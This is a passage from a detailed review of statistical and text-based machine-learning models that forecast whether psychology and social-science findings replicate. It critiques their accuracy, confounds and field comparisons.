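In the first, they removed the labels for economics, social psychology and cognitive psychology. Performance hardly changed, but replication rates may still differ across disciplines, since other features could capture much of the difference. The social psychology studies had smaller effects than the cognitive ones (an average correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.47), larger p-values (0.017 compared with 0.010) and more interactions.

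In the second, they removed everything about the replication, and the predictions again got no worse. Nearly all the replications had large samples, so there was little variation in sample size to learn from. Two opposing influences may also have offset each other. A larger replication is more likely to detect a true effect, but replicators choose large samples when the original effect is small, and small effects are harder to replicate. Planned sample size can therefore look irrelevant even though it matters.

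The third test kept only the original effect size and p-value. The forest became less accurate, but still did about as well as the linear model with all the features. Most of the forest's advantage over guessing came from these two features, and the others together added modestly to its accuracy.

How much they added is uncertain. With 131 studies, an AUC near 0.77 has a standard error of roughly 0.04. Comparing models on the same studies reduces the noise, but a difference of a few hundredths could still be due to chance. Altmejd and colleagues say it is hard to be sure because accuracy varied so much between test sets. An earlier analysis of the psychology project had suggested that features such as the researchers' experience were unimportant.

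The main comparison lacks the opposite model, one that drops effect size, p-value and post-hoc power and keeps every other feature. Such a model would show how well replicability can be predicted from authors, citations, page counts and study type alone.

### Interaction effects

Only 8 of the 41 interaction effects replicated (20%), compared with 48 of the 90 other findings (53%). This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval about 18 to 50 percentage points). A rule that predicts failure for every interaction and success for everything else would have been right for 81 of the 131 studies (62%). Always predicting failure would have been right for 57%, and the rule achieves about a third of the full forest's improvement over that.

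Altmejd and colleagues suggest two reasons why interaction effects in the original studies might be unreliable. One is measurement error in either variable. If both variables are measured with a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of their variation is real, the reliability of their product is only about 0.64 when the two are unrelated. The other is that researchers may search for significant subgroups after the main effect fails to appear, which Andrew Gelman described as an "escape valve".

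They also suggest that the lower success rate for interactions could be spurious, because interactions need larger samples than main effects and their replications may have had too little power.

If interactions and main effects in the sample were equally likely to be real, replications of real interactions must have had only about 32% power to produce their 20% success rate. This rough estimate assumes that replications of real main effects had 92% power, in which case the 53% success rate for main effects implies that about 57% of the findings were real.

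The winner's curse makes this more plausible. If the original interaction studies had 20% power, their significant estimates would average more than twice the true effect. A replication planned for 92% power to detect an effect of the estimated size would have about 32% power to detect the true effect.

The replications may well have been too small, but in this scenario that is because the original studies were too small. The label "interaction" would still indicate a real weakness in the original research, a sample too small for the question. But many of the 33 interactions that failed to replicate could be real effects that neither study could measure well. A predictor trained on these outcomes learns that interactions tend to fail, but it can't learn how many of them are false.

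### Whether the same cues lead in later models

Strength of evidence also predicts replication in simpler analyses. Gordon and colleagues split the findings from several forecasting projects by p-value. About 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest.

Heyard and Held (2025), in *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*, reanalysed 87 of the pairs that Altmejd and colleagues had coded. They modelled how much smaller the effect was in the replication than in the original, rather than whether the replication succeeded. They included the original study's standard error from the start, because imprecise studies should exaggerate effects more, and then searched thousands of combinations of other features.

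Effects from less precise studies shrank more. In the simpler of the two main models, the search added only two features, the number of authors and the share of authors who were men. Effects shrank more in papers with more authors and less in papers with a larger share of men. The estimated difference for one extra author was about the same as for cutting a study's sample from 103 people to 56, although the confidence interval for the number of authors extended down to zero.

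An extra author is unlikely to damage a study that much, so the number of authors is probably a proxy for something the model lacked. Heyard and Held call their analysis exploratory and warn that other variables may confound any of these associations. They did not consider whether the effect was an interaction, which is an obvious possible confounder.

When people code features by hand, someone has to find the right test in each paper. Wu, Nivargi and colleagues (2021) automated this step in *Predicting the Reproducibility of Social and Behavioral Science Papers*. Their software processed 139 papers and extracted 41 features from each, including citation counts, university rankings, funding and p-values. The share of references that were self-citations and the number of authors were most strongly related to replication, while the p-value was not among the leading features.

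This ranking reflects the quality of the extraction more than it reflects what predicts replication. The software recovered a sample size from only 14 of the 139 papers, so the team left sample size out. It used the smallest p-value anywhere in the paper, which may not belong to the finding that others tried to replicate. Author counts and reference lists are much easier to extract correctly. A model trained on accurate data about authors and poor data about statistics will make authors look more important than they are.

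The citation features include total citations up to the year of data collection, which was years after the replication results for most of these papers had come out. Some of those citations may have been reactions to a failed replication, information that would not be available when forecasting new replications.

Wu and colleagues also ranked the features by mutual information and reported that the two measures produced different sets. But the features on their top-ten list for mutual information score between 0 and 0.07, while the number of authors, which is not on the list, scores 0.72. The list therefore appears to contain the weakest features instead of the strongest, so the two rankings may differ less than they seem to.

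The classifiers were not very accurate either. The best had an F1 score of 0.68. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds. This classifier's recall was 0.99, which implies a precision of only about 0.52. Labelling every paper positive would give an F1 of 0.67 in an evenly divided sample. A ranking based on such a weak signal is poor evidence about which cues matter. An artificial prediction market using these 41 features was later reported to be 89.4% accurate, but according to *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration* (2022), that figure covers only the papers on which its trading algorithms placed bets, about a third of the test set.

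In *Toward A Robust Method for Understanding the Replicability of Research* (2021), Ben Gelman (not the statistician Andrew Gelman), Clark and colleagues trained a random forest modelled on the one from 2019. It used only two features, the p-value and whether the paper reported an effect size. It classified 10 of 11 test papers correctly, while always predicting failure would have been right for 7. The second feature describes how authors report their results and does not measure how large the effect was. Gelman and colleagues say that their test set is too small to settle which features work best.

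Readers' impressions seem less useful than statistics. *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* (2022) describes a model whose three features are laypeople's average ratings of whether a study would replicate, how accessible it was and how surprising its result was. On 89 studies from the psychology project, the model had an AUC of about 0.6 and was no more accurate than always predicting failure.

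Experts' impressions may themselves follow a few simple cues. In *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*, Fanelli, Tan and colleagues (2025) scored each biomedical experiment by dividing its effect size by the complexity of the procedure needed to repeat it. Experts rated experiments with higher scores as more likely to replicate. The replication results were not yet available, so the study does not show whether the experts' predictions were accurate.

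### A test on mostly new studies

Most of these models share a data source. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology supplied 69 of the 87 pairs that Heyard and Held analysed and 99 of the 139 papers in the dataset of Wu and colleagues. The number of authors ranks near the top of the predictors in several of these analyses, but this is partly one finding counted several times. Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), in *Eleven years of student replication projects*, warn that much of what researchers believe about replicability may be overfitted to that project's 100 studies.

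They assembled 176 replications by students in a graduate methods course at Stanford, only four of which had been part of the psychology project. The students chose the studies themselves and had small budgets, so their replications typically had slightly fewer participants than the originals. The teaching staff and one of the authors rated how well each study had replicated, and the average rating was 49%.

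The strongest cue was a within-participants design, in which each person takes part in every condition. Altmejd and colleagues had not highlighted this cue. Studies with this design had an average replication score of 65%, compared with 36% for studies that compared different groups of people. The original effect size was the other strong predictor. Both remained the leading cues when Boyce and colleagues put all the features into one regression, although the estimates were very uncertain.

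Within-participants designs have an advantage because they are more precise. If a person's scores in two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a within-participants comparison has half the standard error of a comparison between two groups with the same total number of people, which is the same reduction as quadrupling the sample would give. An interaction test, by contrast, doubles the standard error. A model can therefore use both cues to judge how precise a study is for its size.

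The correlation has other possible explanations. Researchers tend to use the two designs for different kinds of question, and within-participants studies are more common in some subfields. Participants who see every condition may also guess what the experiment is about and change their behaviour. Boyce and colleagues note that such a reaction could replicate reliably even if the effect being tested did not exist. They therefore advise against treating the correlation as a reason to prefer within-participants designs.

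Sample size did not predict success in the student data. Its correlation with the replication score was −0.11, which is compatible with zero. Increasing the sample is one of the surest ways to make a given study more reliable, but researchers recruit more people when they expect a small effect and fewer when each person takes part in every condition. These choices can hide the benefit of a larger sample when different studies are compared, so a model trained on such data could give sample size little weight.

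The table compares the main models. Their performance figures use different measures and are not directly comparable.

| Model | Data | Leading cues | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altmejd and colleagues | 131 pairs | Post-hoc power, p-value, effect size | AUC 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Heyard and Held | 87 of those pairs | Standard error, number of authors, share of men among authors | Unexplained variance between pairs fell from 0.021 to 0.012 |
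| Wu and colleagues | 139 papers, mostly from the same psychology project | Self-citation, number of authors | F1 of 0.68 |
| Gelman and colleagues | About 150 papers | Used only the p-value and whether an effect size was reported | 10 of 11 test papers correct |
| Boyce and colleagues | 176 student replications | Within-participants design, effect size | No forecasting test |

Effect size is the only leading cue from the 2019 random forest that clearly held up in the student replications. Boyce and colleagues did not code interactions, the number of authors or the length of the paper, so their data can't be used to test those cues. SCORE's 274 claims could provide a larger test, but Tyner and colleagues did not examine which features of a study were associated with successful replication. They cite a companion analysis that found only modest correlations between replication outcomes and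 other indicators of credibility.

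## Models trained on the words of papers

Researchers who build a model on coded features have to decide which facts might matter and then find them in every paper. With a text model, they instead train on the wording of the papers to find word patterns associated with successful replication. This saves labour and may pick up cues that nobody thought to code, but it hides which cues the forecasts depend on.

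The best-known model of this kind comes from Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi's *Estimating the Deep Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020). It uses only a paper's prose, which Uzzi calls its narrative, and not its numbers. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020), an article from Uzzi's business school, explains why they expected this to work. Psychologists who study discourse have found that people phrase sentences differently depending on how confident they are, so a researcher with a half-conscious worry about an experiment might write it up differently without noticing. In Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the “Replication Crisis”* (2023), Uzzi gives the example of a researcher whose participants arrive soaked by rain. The researcher dismisses the rain as irrelevant, but it may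 still affect how they write up the study.

### From words to a forecast

The team first used software to record how often each word appeared next to every other word in two million scientific abstracts. The software turned these patterns into word vectors, the lists of numbers that make up a text embedding. The team could use so many abstracts because this step doesn't require replication outcomes.

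Next, they averaged the vectors of all the words in a paper, giving more weight to words that the paper uses more often. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, and a paper consisted of the word "memory" three times, with the vector (0.2, 0.9), and "surprising" once, with the vector (0.8, 0.1). The paper's vector would be the weighted average, (0.35, 0.70).

A weighted average of word vectors does not depend on the order of the words. "Anger increased donations but sadness did not" and "sadness increased donations but anger did not" have the same vector, although they report opposite findings. A model trained on these averages therefore can't base its predictions on the logic of a paper's argument.

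Finally, the team trained a classifier on the vectors of 96 papers from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, about 60% of which had failed to replicate. The two million abstracts help because many words appear in only one or two of the 96 papers. The classifier can still use such a word if its vector is close to those of more common words.

Ninety-six labels are very few for training a model like this. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024) used vectors of 100 numbers for a similar model. With that many numbers per paper, a simple linear rule can almost always separate 96 papers perfectly, even if the labels are random. A good fit to the training papers is therefore no evidence that the model can predict replicability, so it has to be judged by its tests on other papers.

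Yang and colleagues tested their model on several hundred other studies that researchers had replicated by hand, and reported accuracy of 0.65 to 0.78. *The Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yang, 2019), an earlier conference abstract, reports 317 test studies and a highest AUC of 0.78. The difference between accuracy and AUC matters because a model with an AUC of 0.78 usually gets fewer than 78% of its forecasts right. The random forest of Altmejd and colleagues had about that AUC and was right 70% of the time.

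The spread between 0.65 and 0.78 may not mean much either. If the 317 studies were split into five equal test sets and the model's true accuracy were 70% on each, the best and worst results would still typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance.

Kellogg Insight calls the model roughly as accurate as prediction markets, whose accuracy it puts at 71% to 85%. The model's range is lower at both ends, but the markets forecast different studies. Across 104 replications that Altmejd and colleagues pooled from several projects, markets were right 73% of the time. The model's clear advantage is speed, since it takes minutes to assess a paper and a market takes months.

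### Text against reported statistics

Yang and colleagues found that their model was more accurate when trained on the text of papers than on their reported statistics. Uzzi later put this more strongly, telling Kellogg Insight that the numerical values were "basically uncorrelated with replication".

That is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In Altmejd and colleagues' data, which include the same psychology project, the original p-value and replication success had a rank correlation of magnitude 0.38. Gordon and colleagues found that findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated more than twice as often as the rest. The statistics do predict replication, though a text model may have outperformed a particular statistical model on a small sample.

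Herzenstein and colleagues compared the two kinds of input on 299 replicated studies from psychology and behavioural economics. Their coded features, which they call metadata, included the p-value, effect size, sample size, effect type, keywords and facts about the authors. They trained each model on 80% of the studies, tested it on the rest and averaged the AUC over 10,000 random splits.

| Source of the text | Coded features only | Word vectors only | Both |
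|---|---|---|---|
| The replicated study's section of the paper | 0.696 | 0.703 | 0.721 |
| The whole paper | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.714 |
| The abstract (260 papers with a long enough one) | 0.675 | 0.646 | 0.675 |

Text and coded features predicted replicability about equally well. The word vectors of the study's own section beat the coded features in 53% of the divisions. The words of the abstract added nothing, perhaps because journals prescribe how authors write abstracts, as Herzenstein and colleagues suggest.

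The last column also indicates how much the two inputs overlap. If words and coded features carried entirely separate information, a model using both should have an AUC of about 0.77, assuming both scores follow bell curves. The actual AUC was 0.72. Part of the shortfall may come from the difficulty of fitting so many inputs to so few studies, but much of the information in the words is probably also in the statistics, keywords and author data.

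The words added far more in one test, where Herzenstein and colleagues trained on papers from before 2012 and tested on 63 newer ones. The coded features alone had an AUC of 0.67, and adding word vectors raised it to 0.82. This is encouraging because users would want to forecast newer papers from older ones. But there is only one way to split the papers at that date, so the effect of chance in which 63 papers were tested can't be averaged out.

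### What the bias checks could detect

Yang and colleagues looked for signs that their model relied on something other than the quality of the research. They found no evidence of bias from topic, journal, discipline, persuasion words, or novelty words such as "remarkable" and "unexpected". However, papers that failed to replicate contained more rare combinations of words. According to Kellogg Insight, the predictions hardly changed when the researchers added two sources of human bias, authors' gender and the prestige of their institutions, to the training data.

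With 96 papers, checks like these can rule out only large influences. If the true correlation between a cue and the forecasts were 0.20, a test would miss it half the time. The correlation would have to be about 0.28 for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

Tests that add a cue and look for a change in accuracy are weaker still. Herzenstein and colleagues had three times as many studies, but a single test of that size can still easily miss a useful cue. Their AUC varied between random divisions with a standard deviation of 0.06. Adding all their text measures to the coded features raised the AUC by about 0.03 on average, but not at all in 30% of the divisions.

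Another problem, which more data would not solve, is that adding a cue changes nothing if the text already reveals it. Similarly, removing the discipline labels hardly changed the 2019 random forest. A model could infer the discipline from a paper's vocabulary and make the same predictions with or without a separate column for it. The check works better for an author's gender, which the text of a psychology experiment rarely reveals.

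A text model is also likely to use a study's discipline as a cue. Cognitive findings replicated about twice as often as social ones in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, so a forecaster who knew only whether a study was cognitive or social would have an AUC of 0.63 on those findings.

The result for novelty and persuasion words is a little more informative, because a short list of words is easy to count and the team had specific words in mind, but it only makes a strong relationship unlikely. It also doesn't support Uzzi's idea that authors' doubts show in their prose, since their use of such words is one of the more obvious places to look for those doubts. Uzzi says the team does not know what pattern the model uses.

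### The 2023 model

The same three researchers later trained a larger model on the main texts of 388 replicated studies, after removing statistics such as p-values and sample sizes. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) used this model to score 14,126 psychology papers. (Wu Youyou's papers appear under either Wu or Youyou.)

This model combined word vectors with TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". In its basic form, TF-IDF multiplies the number of times a word appears in a paper by

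log(number of papers / number of papers containing the word).

A word that appears in all 388 papers gets a weight of log(1), which is zero. A word that appears in only ten of them gets log(38.8), or about 3.7, for each use. This weighting plays down common words, such as "participants", and emphasizes words that set papers apart. Many of those words name topics, tasks and equipment, so the method makes a paper's subject easier to detect.

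A random forest and a logistic regression then turned the weighted words into a replication score. Kellogg Insight gives the model's accuracy as about 75%, but that seems closer to its AUC of 0.74. The model's predictions were correct 68% of the time, a figure Fanelli and colleagues also cite for forecasts from article text.

Wu, Yang and Uzzi argued that the model tracks the substance of a study. Its scores correlated with the original p-value (−0.42) and with sample size (0.31), so papers with stronger evidence and larger samples tended to score higher. The team had deleted these numbers from the text, so the model must have found something in the words that is associated with strong evidence.

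That is true, but whatever the model picks up need not be a sign of careful research. Deleting the number of participants still leaves words like "brain scanner" or "online survey", which are strong clues to how large the sample probably was. Topic words can produce a correlation with p-values in the same way. In the data of Altmejd and colleagues, the social psychology studies had larger p-values on average than the cognitive ones. A model that simply gave low scores to papers with the vocabulary of social psychology would therefore have scores that correlate negatively with p-values, even though it couldn't distinguish the social psychology papers with stronger evidence from the rest.

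One could separate these explanations by calculating the correlation within each subfield, where topic words can contribute less to it. The correlations are also moderate. Differences in p-value account for about 18% of the variation in scores, and differences in sample size for about 10%.

Uzzi's two claims are also in tension. If the reported numbers were uncorrelated with replication, it would not count in a model's favor that its scores follow them.

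### The reanalysis

*Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023), a letter to the journal, reports an attempt to rebuild the model. Wu, Yang and Uzzi had shared their data and part of their code, which was in Java, and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos rewrote the model in Python.

Of the 388 entries, 37 were duplicates of papers already in the data. Three papers had conflicting labels, because one replication of each had succeeded and another had failed. Duplicates are a problem when researchers test a model on held-out data, because the model can get the answer right by recognizing a paper from its training set. If researchers hold out a random fifth of the entries, the other copy of a duplicate in the test set will be in the training set about four times out of five.

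Mottelson and Kontogiorgos first ran the model on the original data and then built a corrected version without the duplicates and the conflicting entries.

| | 2023 model | Direct rerun | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the data | 388 | 388 | 348 |
| AUC | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 68% | 63% | 70% |
| Correlation of scores with p-value | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| Correlation with sample size | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
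| Correlation with number of words | – | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Correlation with number of nouns | – | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The corrected version was slightly more accurate than the original, so there is no sign that the duplicates had inflated the published accuracy by much. The comparison is not clean, though, because Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also retuned the model and dropped both the word vectors and the logistic regression. The corrected version used only weighted word counts and a random forest, so a model can apparently predict replication from these texts without information about how words relate to each other.

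The duplicates can't explain the weaker correlation with p-values either, since it was already −0.23 in the direct rerun, which still contained them. The drop must come from differences between the two versions of the code or the analysis. A correlation that nearly halves when someone else programs the same method is weak evidence that the model tracks substance. The rerun correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.41 to −0.04 if it is based on 100 papers, as the language correlations in the letter are. The correlation with sample size, however, was stronger in the rerun than in the original.

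Mottelson and Kontogiorgos then tested whether the scores also correlate with features of language that have no obvious bearing on replicability. Of 220 commonly used linguistic features, 75 correlated significantly with the scores. If none were related to the scores, about 11 would be expected to do so by chance. After they corrected for the number of tests, five correlations remained significant. The strongest correlation they report was with the number of named entities, such as people, places and organizations (−0.45).

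Both numbers are easy to over-read. Many of the 220 features measure nearly the same thing, since a longer text has more words, more nouns and more of most other things that software can count. One real relationship, or one accident, can therefore make dozens of features significant at once, and 75 significant features are not 75 separate cues. The drop to five doesn't show that the other 70 were flukes either. A common correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, and with 100 papers a correlation then has to exceed about 0.36 to count. The correlation of −0.23 with the p-value would fail that standard too. (It doesn't have to meet it, because researchers had a reason to test that relationship before they looked.)

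In the direct rerun, the model's scores correlated about as strongly with the number of words (0.24) as with the p-value (−0.23). If the correlation with the p-value is evidence that the model tracks the strength of a study, the correlation with the number of words is equally good evidence that it tracks length. This is the strongest objection to the original argument, and it doesn't depend on any correction.

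Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) answered this letter and another critical one, from a group led by the psychologist Molly Crockett, in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*. Two members of that group, who write the newsletter AI Snake Oil, complain in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* that the reply did not engage with the substance of their points. They also conclude from the reanalysis that the model relied on the style of language. The evidence does not establish this, because a correlation between scores and noun counts may arise from topic or from real differences in how researchers ran their studies. To show reliance on style, someone would have to change a paper's style without changing the study and see whether the score changes.

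The original team has one better argument against the charge that its model merely recognizes fields. It trained a model on one subfield and tested it on another, where most topic words are different. If predictions remain accurate there, topic can't be the whole explanation. AI Snake Oil objects that this test does not address other differences between the training papers and the thousands the model later scored. The training papers came mostly from prestigious journals, and replicators had considered all of them important enough to repeat. They may also come disproportionately from certain regions, where writing style may differ.

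### Longer texts and longer papers

The two main lines of research produced opposite results on length. In the reanalysis, papers with more words got higher replication scores. In the regression that Altmejd and colleagues fitted to their coded features, longer papers were less likely to replicate.

The two results are based on different measures of length. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos counted words in the text, while Altmejd and colleagues used the page count of the published paper. Some journals fit far more words on a page than others, and page counts can include tables, figures and references. The 2019 data also include economics papers, whereas the text model used only psychology papers.

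The studies also used different outcomes. Altmejd and colleagues related length to actual replication results, while Mottelson and Kontogiorgos related it to the scores of a model that is wrong about a third of the time. The latter result shows that the model gives longer texts higher scores, which would be an error if longer texts don't replicate more often.

The signs could differ even with the same measure and the same outcome, because the 2019 regression holds other features constant and a simple correlation does not. Suppose 80% of short papers and 70% of long papers replicate when the statistical evidence is strong, and 40% and 30% do when it is weak. Long papers do worse in both groups. But if three quarters of the long papers have strong evidence and only a quarter of the short ones do, 60% of all long papers replicate, compared with 50% of all short ones. Length would then have a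 negative weight in a regression that includes the strength of the evidence, but a positive simple correlation with replication.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, and chance could account for some of the gap, since the confidence interval for the correlation of 0.24 extends down to about 0.05. Anyone with the 131 pairs from 2019 could largely settle the question by counting words as well as pages and calculating the relationship with and without the other features.

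If the sign still changed from one set of papers to the next, length would almost certainly be standing in for something else, such as the journal or the number of experiments in a paper. The weight a model gives to length could then have the wrong sign in another literature. Padding a manuscript might also raise its score under the text model and lower it under the coded-feature model, without making the experiment any more likely to replicate.

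## Subfield, journal and author record

A paper's subfield, journal and author record are easy to look up, but they describe where the paper came from, not the study itself. Hundreds of other papers, good and bad, share the same subfield or journal. In the largest study of such cues, Wu, Yang and Uzzi used their 2023 text model to score 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals published over two decades.

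### Scores for 14,126 papers

The mean score was 0.42, according to Kellogg Insight. Scores differed between subfields and between experiments and other kinds of study:

| Group of papers | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Personality psychology | 0.55 |
| Organizational psychology | 0.50 |
| Social psychology | 0.37 |
| Developmental psychology | 0.36 |
| Experiments, all subfields | 0.39 |
| Other studies, all subfields | 0.50 |

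The figures for personality and developmental psychology come from the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*, and the one for social psychology comes from the magazine Big Think. Experiments scored lower than other studies in every subfield. Papers scored higher if their authors had more publications and citations. University prestige and a paper's own citations made no difference. Papers with more media attention scored lower, and Kellogg Insight calls media attention the biggest correlate of predicted failure.

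These are all model scores. Nobody has repeated the 14,126 studies, but the coverage often treats the scores as outcomes. For example, Medical Xpress' *New AI tool identifies factors that predict the reproducibility of psychology research* (2023) reports that non-experimental papers are "around 1.3 times more likely to be reproducible", which is 0.50 divided by 0.39. The team found only that a model whose forecasts are right about two thirds of the time gives these papers higher scores.

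The large sample doesn't help much here, because averaging over thousands of papers removes random errors but not systematic ones. If the model underrates papers that sound like developmental psychology, that field's average will be too low however many papers it covers. Even the overall mean of 0.42 isn't an independent estimate of how much of psychology replicates, because a classifier that can't distinguish between papers gives them scores near the success rate in its training data. In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, one source of replication outcomes for such models, that rate was just under 40%.

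The philosopher Carole Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, uses the term "inference by false ascent" for taking a measure designed for one purpose, describing it in more abstract terms, and then using it for anything the abstract description covers. One of her examples is the journal impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. It began as a way to help librarians choose subscriptions, but people later treated it as a measure of "scientific impact", and then of the quality of individual articles and authors. Lee argues that the same thing happened with her main case study, the models that Yang, Wu and Uzzi published in 2020, including their first text model. The training labels were the replication teams' own judgements of success, but the models' creators described their work as predicting "replicability" and then recommended it as a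 way to improve confidence in findings.

### Subfield or journal

The difference between experiments and other studies can't fully explain the gap between subfields. If only the type of study mattered, every subfield's mean would fall between 0.39 (all experiments) and 0.50 (no experiments). The mean for personality psychology is above this range, and the means for social and developmental psychology are below it.

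The journals are one possible explanation. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos point out that the subfields were mostly defined by journal, so a journal's prestige, language style and text restrictions can all affect its subfield's score. For example, scores in their rerun had a correlation of 0.24 with word count. If one journal's papers were one standard deviation longer than average, this correlation alone would raise their expected scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An effect of the journal's word limit could then look like a difference between subfields.

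To separate subfield from journal, researchers need several subfields within one journal or one subfield across several journals, so more papers from the same six journals wouldn't help. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology allows a small comparison of subfields within one journal, with real replication outcomes, because one of its three journals, *Psychological Science*, publishes both cognitive and social psychology.

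| | Cognitive psychology | Social psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist journal | 13 of 27 replicated (48%) | 7 of 31 replicated (23%) |
| *Psychological Science* | 8 of 15 replicated (53%) | 7 of 24 replicated (29%) |

The gap is about as large within *Psychological Science* as between the two specialist journals, which suggests that it comes from what the two groups study and how they study it rather than from the journal. This evidence is weak because there are so few papers that the 95% confidence interval for the gap within *Psychological Science* runs from about −7 to 55 percentage points. The comparison also provides no evidence about personality or developmental psychology.

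The low score for developmental psychology depended partly on flaws in the training data. When Mottelson and Kontogiorgos removed duplicates and conflicting labels from that data and scored the subfields again, the mean for developmental psychology rose notably. Wu, Yang and Uzzi had suggested that the subfield scores poorly because it focuses on children and life courses, where large samples are hard to collect under controlled conditions. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the rise, since the developmental papers hadn't changed.

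Removing 40 of 388 entries could move a whole subfield in the ranking, probably because a model learns how to weight words such as "toddler" from the few training papers that contain them. Suppose three of five such papers failed to replicate. If one of the failures appears twice in the data, the apparent failure rate rises from 60% to 67%, and the model applies this higher rate to every paper about toddlers that it scores. Mottelson and Kontogiorgos also changed the model's settings and inputs, so the duplicates may not be the whole cause. Either way, the ranking of subfields depended on choices that have nothing to do with developmental psychology.

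### Papers unlike the training data

Molly Crockett's group raised a more general objection in a 2023 letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability*, about what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. A model's measured accuracy applies to cases like those in its training and test data, and can fall sharply when new cases differ even slightly. In AI Snake Oil, two of the letter's co-authors describe the 14,126 papers as coming from journals and subfields "drastically different" from those of the 388 training papers.

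The range of psychology studies that researchers have replicated supports this. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, sorted 190 replications from eight collections by the original journal's area: clinical, cognitive, social, judgement and decision making, general psychology, marketing, and "other". Developmental, personality and organizational psychology had no categories of their own, although they are three of the six subfields that the text model scored.

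The mismatch is probably worst for the studies where the model would be most useful. Brian Uzzi told Kellogg Insight that the model could be especially helpful for studies that take ten years or involve hard-to-reach groups, because nobody is likely to repeat them. But for the same reason, hardly any such studies have replication outcomes, so the model has had few to learn from.

Wu, Yang and Uzzi answer with a cross-subfield test, in which they trained the model on one subfield and tested it on another. Critics object that the training papers differ from the others in more than subfield, but another limitation matters more for the subfield scores. The test mainly shows whether the model can rank papers within the new subfield, particularly if the researchers measure success with AUC. Comparing subfields also requires the average score in each to be right. If every developmental paper's score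 were 0.15 too low, the AUC within that subfield would not change, but the comparison with personality psychology would be badly wrong. The cross-subfield tests therefore give some support to using the model to choose among papers in one subfield, but much less to using it to rank subfields.

### Actual replication rates by field

SCORE provides both replication outcomes and researchers' forecasts for six broad fields. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) reports an August 2019 survey in which 226 people, mostly academics, forecast the replication rate in each field before the results existed. The table compares their average forecasts with the results that Tyner and colleagues reported in 2026.

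| Field | Papers | Forecast | Replicated | Median correlation, original | Median correlation, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 13 | 42% | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 49% | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 45% | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 58 | 42% | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 36 | 43% | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 58% | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

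The forecasters expected economics to do best and education to come joint last, but economics did worst and education did best. Participants with an interest in economics may have been slightly biased toward it, since they gave it higher forecasts than the others did.

SCORE doesn't show that education research is more replicable than economics, and it gives no good reason to rank any of the six fields, although it can't rule out sizeable differences. The 95% confidence interval for education, based on 13 papers, runs from roughly 37% to 89%. The interval for economics runs from about 23% to 62%, which includes the forecast of 58%. If all six fields had the same true rate, differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance about 76% of the time. That figure falls to 13% when each claim counts separately, but claims from the same paper aren't fully independent. Even between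 psychology and business, the two fields with the most papers, the true gap would have to be about 30 percentage points for this kind of comparison to detect it 80% of the time.

The ranking also depends on how one measures success. Sociology is slightly above average by the usual criterion, but its median correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.03, the largest proportional drop of the six. Economics had the lowest success rate but kept almost half of its original median correlation.

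Some apparent differences between fields are really differences between replication projects. Schimmack reports that 37% of the psychology findings in his 222 results replicated, compared with 51% of those from other social sciences. But 88 of his 130 psychology findings came from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which covered only psychology papers from 2008, and only 33% of these replicated. His figures imply that about 45% of the psychology findings from SCORE replicated. That leaves a gap of around 6 points instead of 14, which could easily be due to chance. A replication predictor trained on the pooled data would still learn that psychology findings are less likely to replicate.

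SCORE also offers indirect evidence on the text model's lower scores for experiments. Some SCORE teams collected new data, while others tested the claim on existing data that the original study had not used. At the paper level, 47.8% of the first group and 51.4% of the second replicated. This is only a rough comparison of experiments with other studies, because experiments can rarely be repeated with existing data, but new surveys also need new data. The difference is much smaller than the one between 0.39 and 0.50 in the model's scores, though the uncertainty is large enough that a gap of that size remains possible.

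The forecasters expected replication rates to rise with publication year, from 43% for papers from 2009 and 2010 to 55% for those from 2017 and 2018. The text model's average scores also rose between 2010 and 2019. Tyner and colleagues, however, found no significant effect of publication year on replication outcomes.

If a forecaster already knows a study's design and p-value, the name of its field probably adds little, since Altmejd and colleagues' random forest did about as well without discipline labels. Vu and Faridani's estimates are some evidence against this. They give findings with the same p-value a lower chance of replicating in the *Nature* and *Science* project than in experimental economics, perhaps because some literatures test less plausible hypotheses.

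A direct test would regress SCORE's outcomes on p-value, sample size and design, then add field to see whether the forecasts improve. The data are open, but with 164 papers the test could detect only a large effect of field.

### Citations

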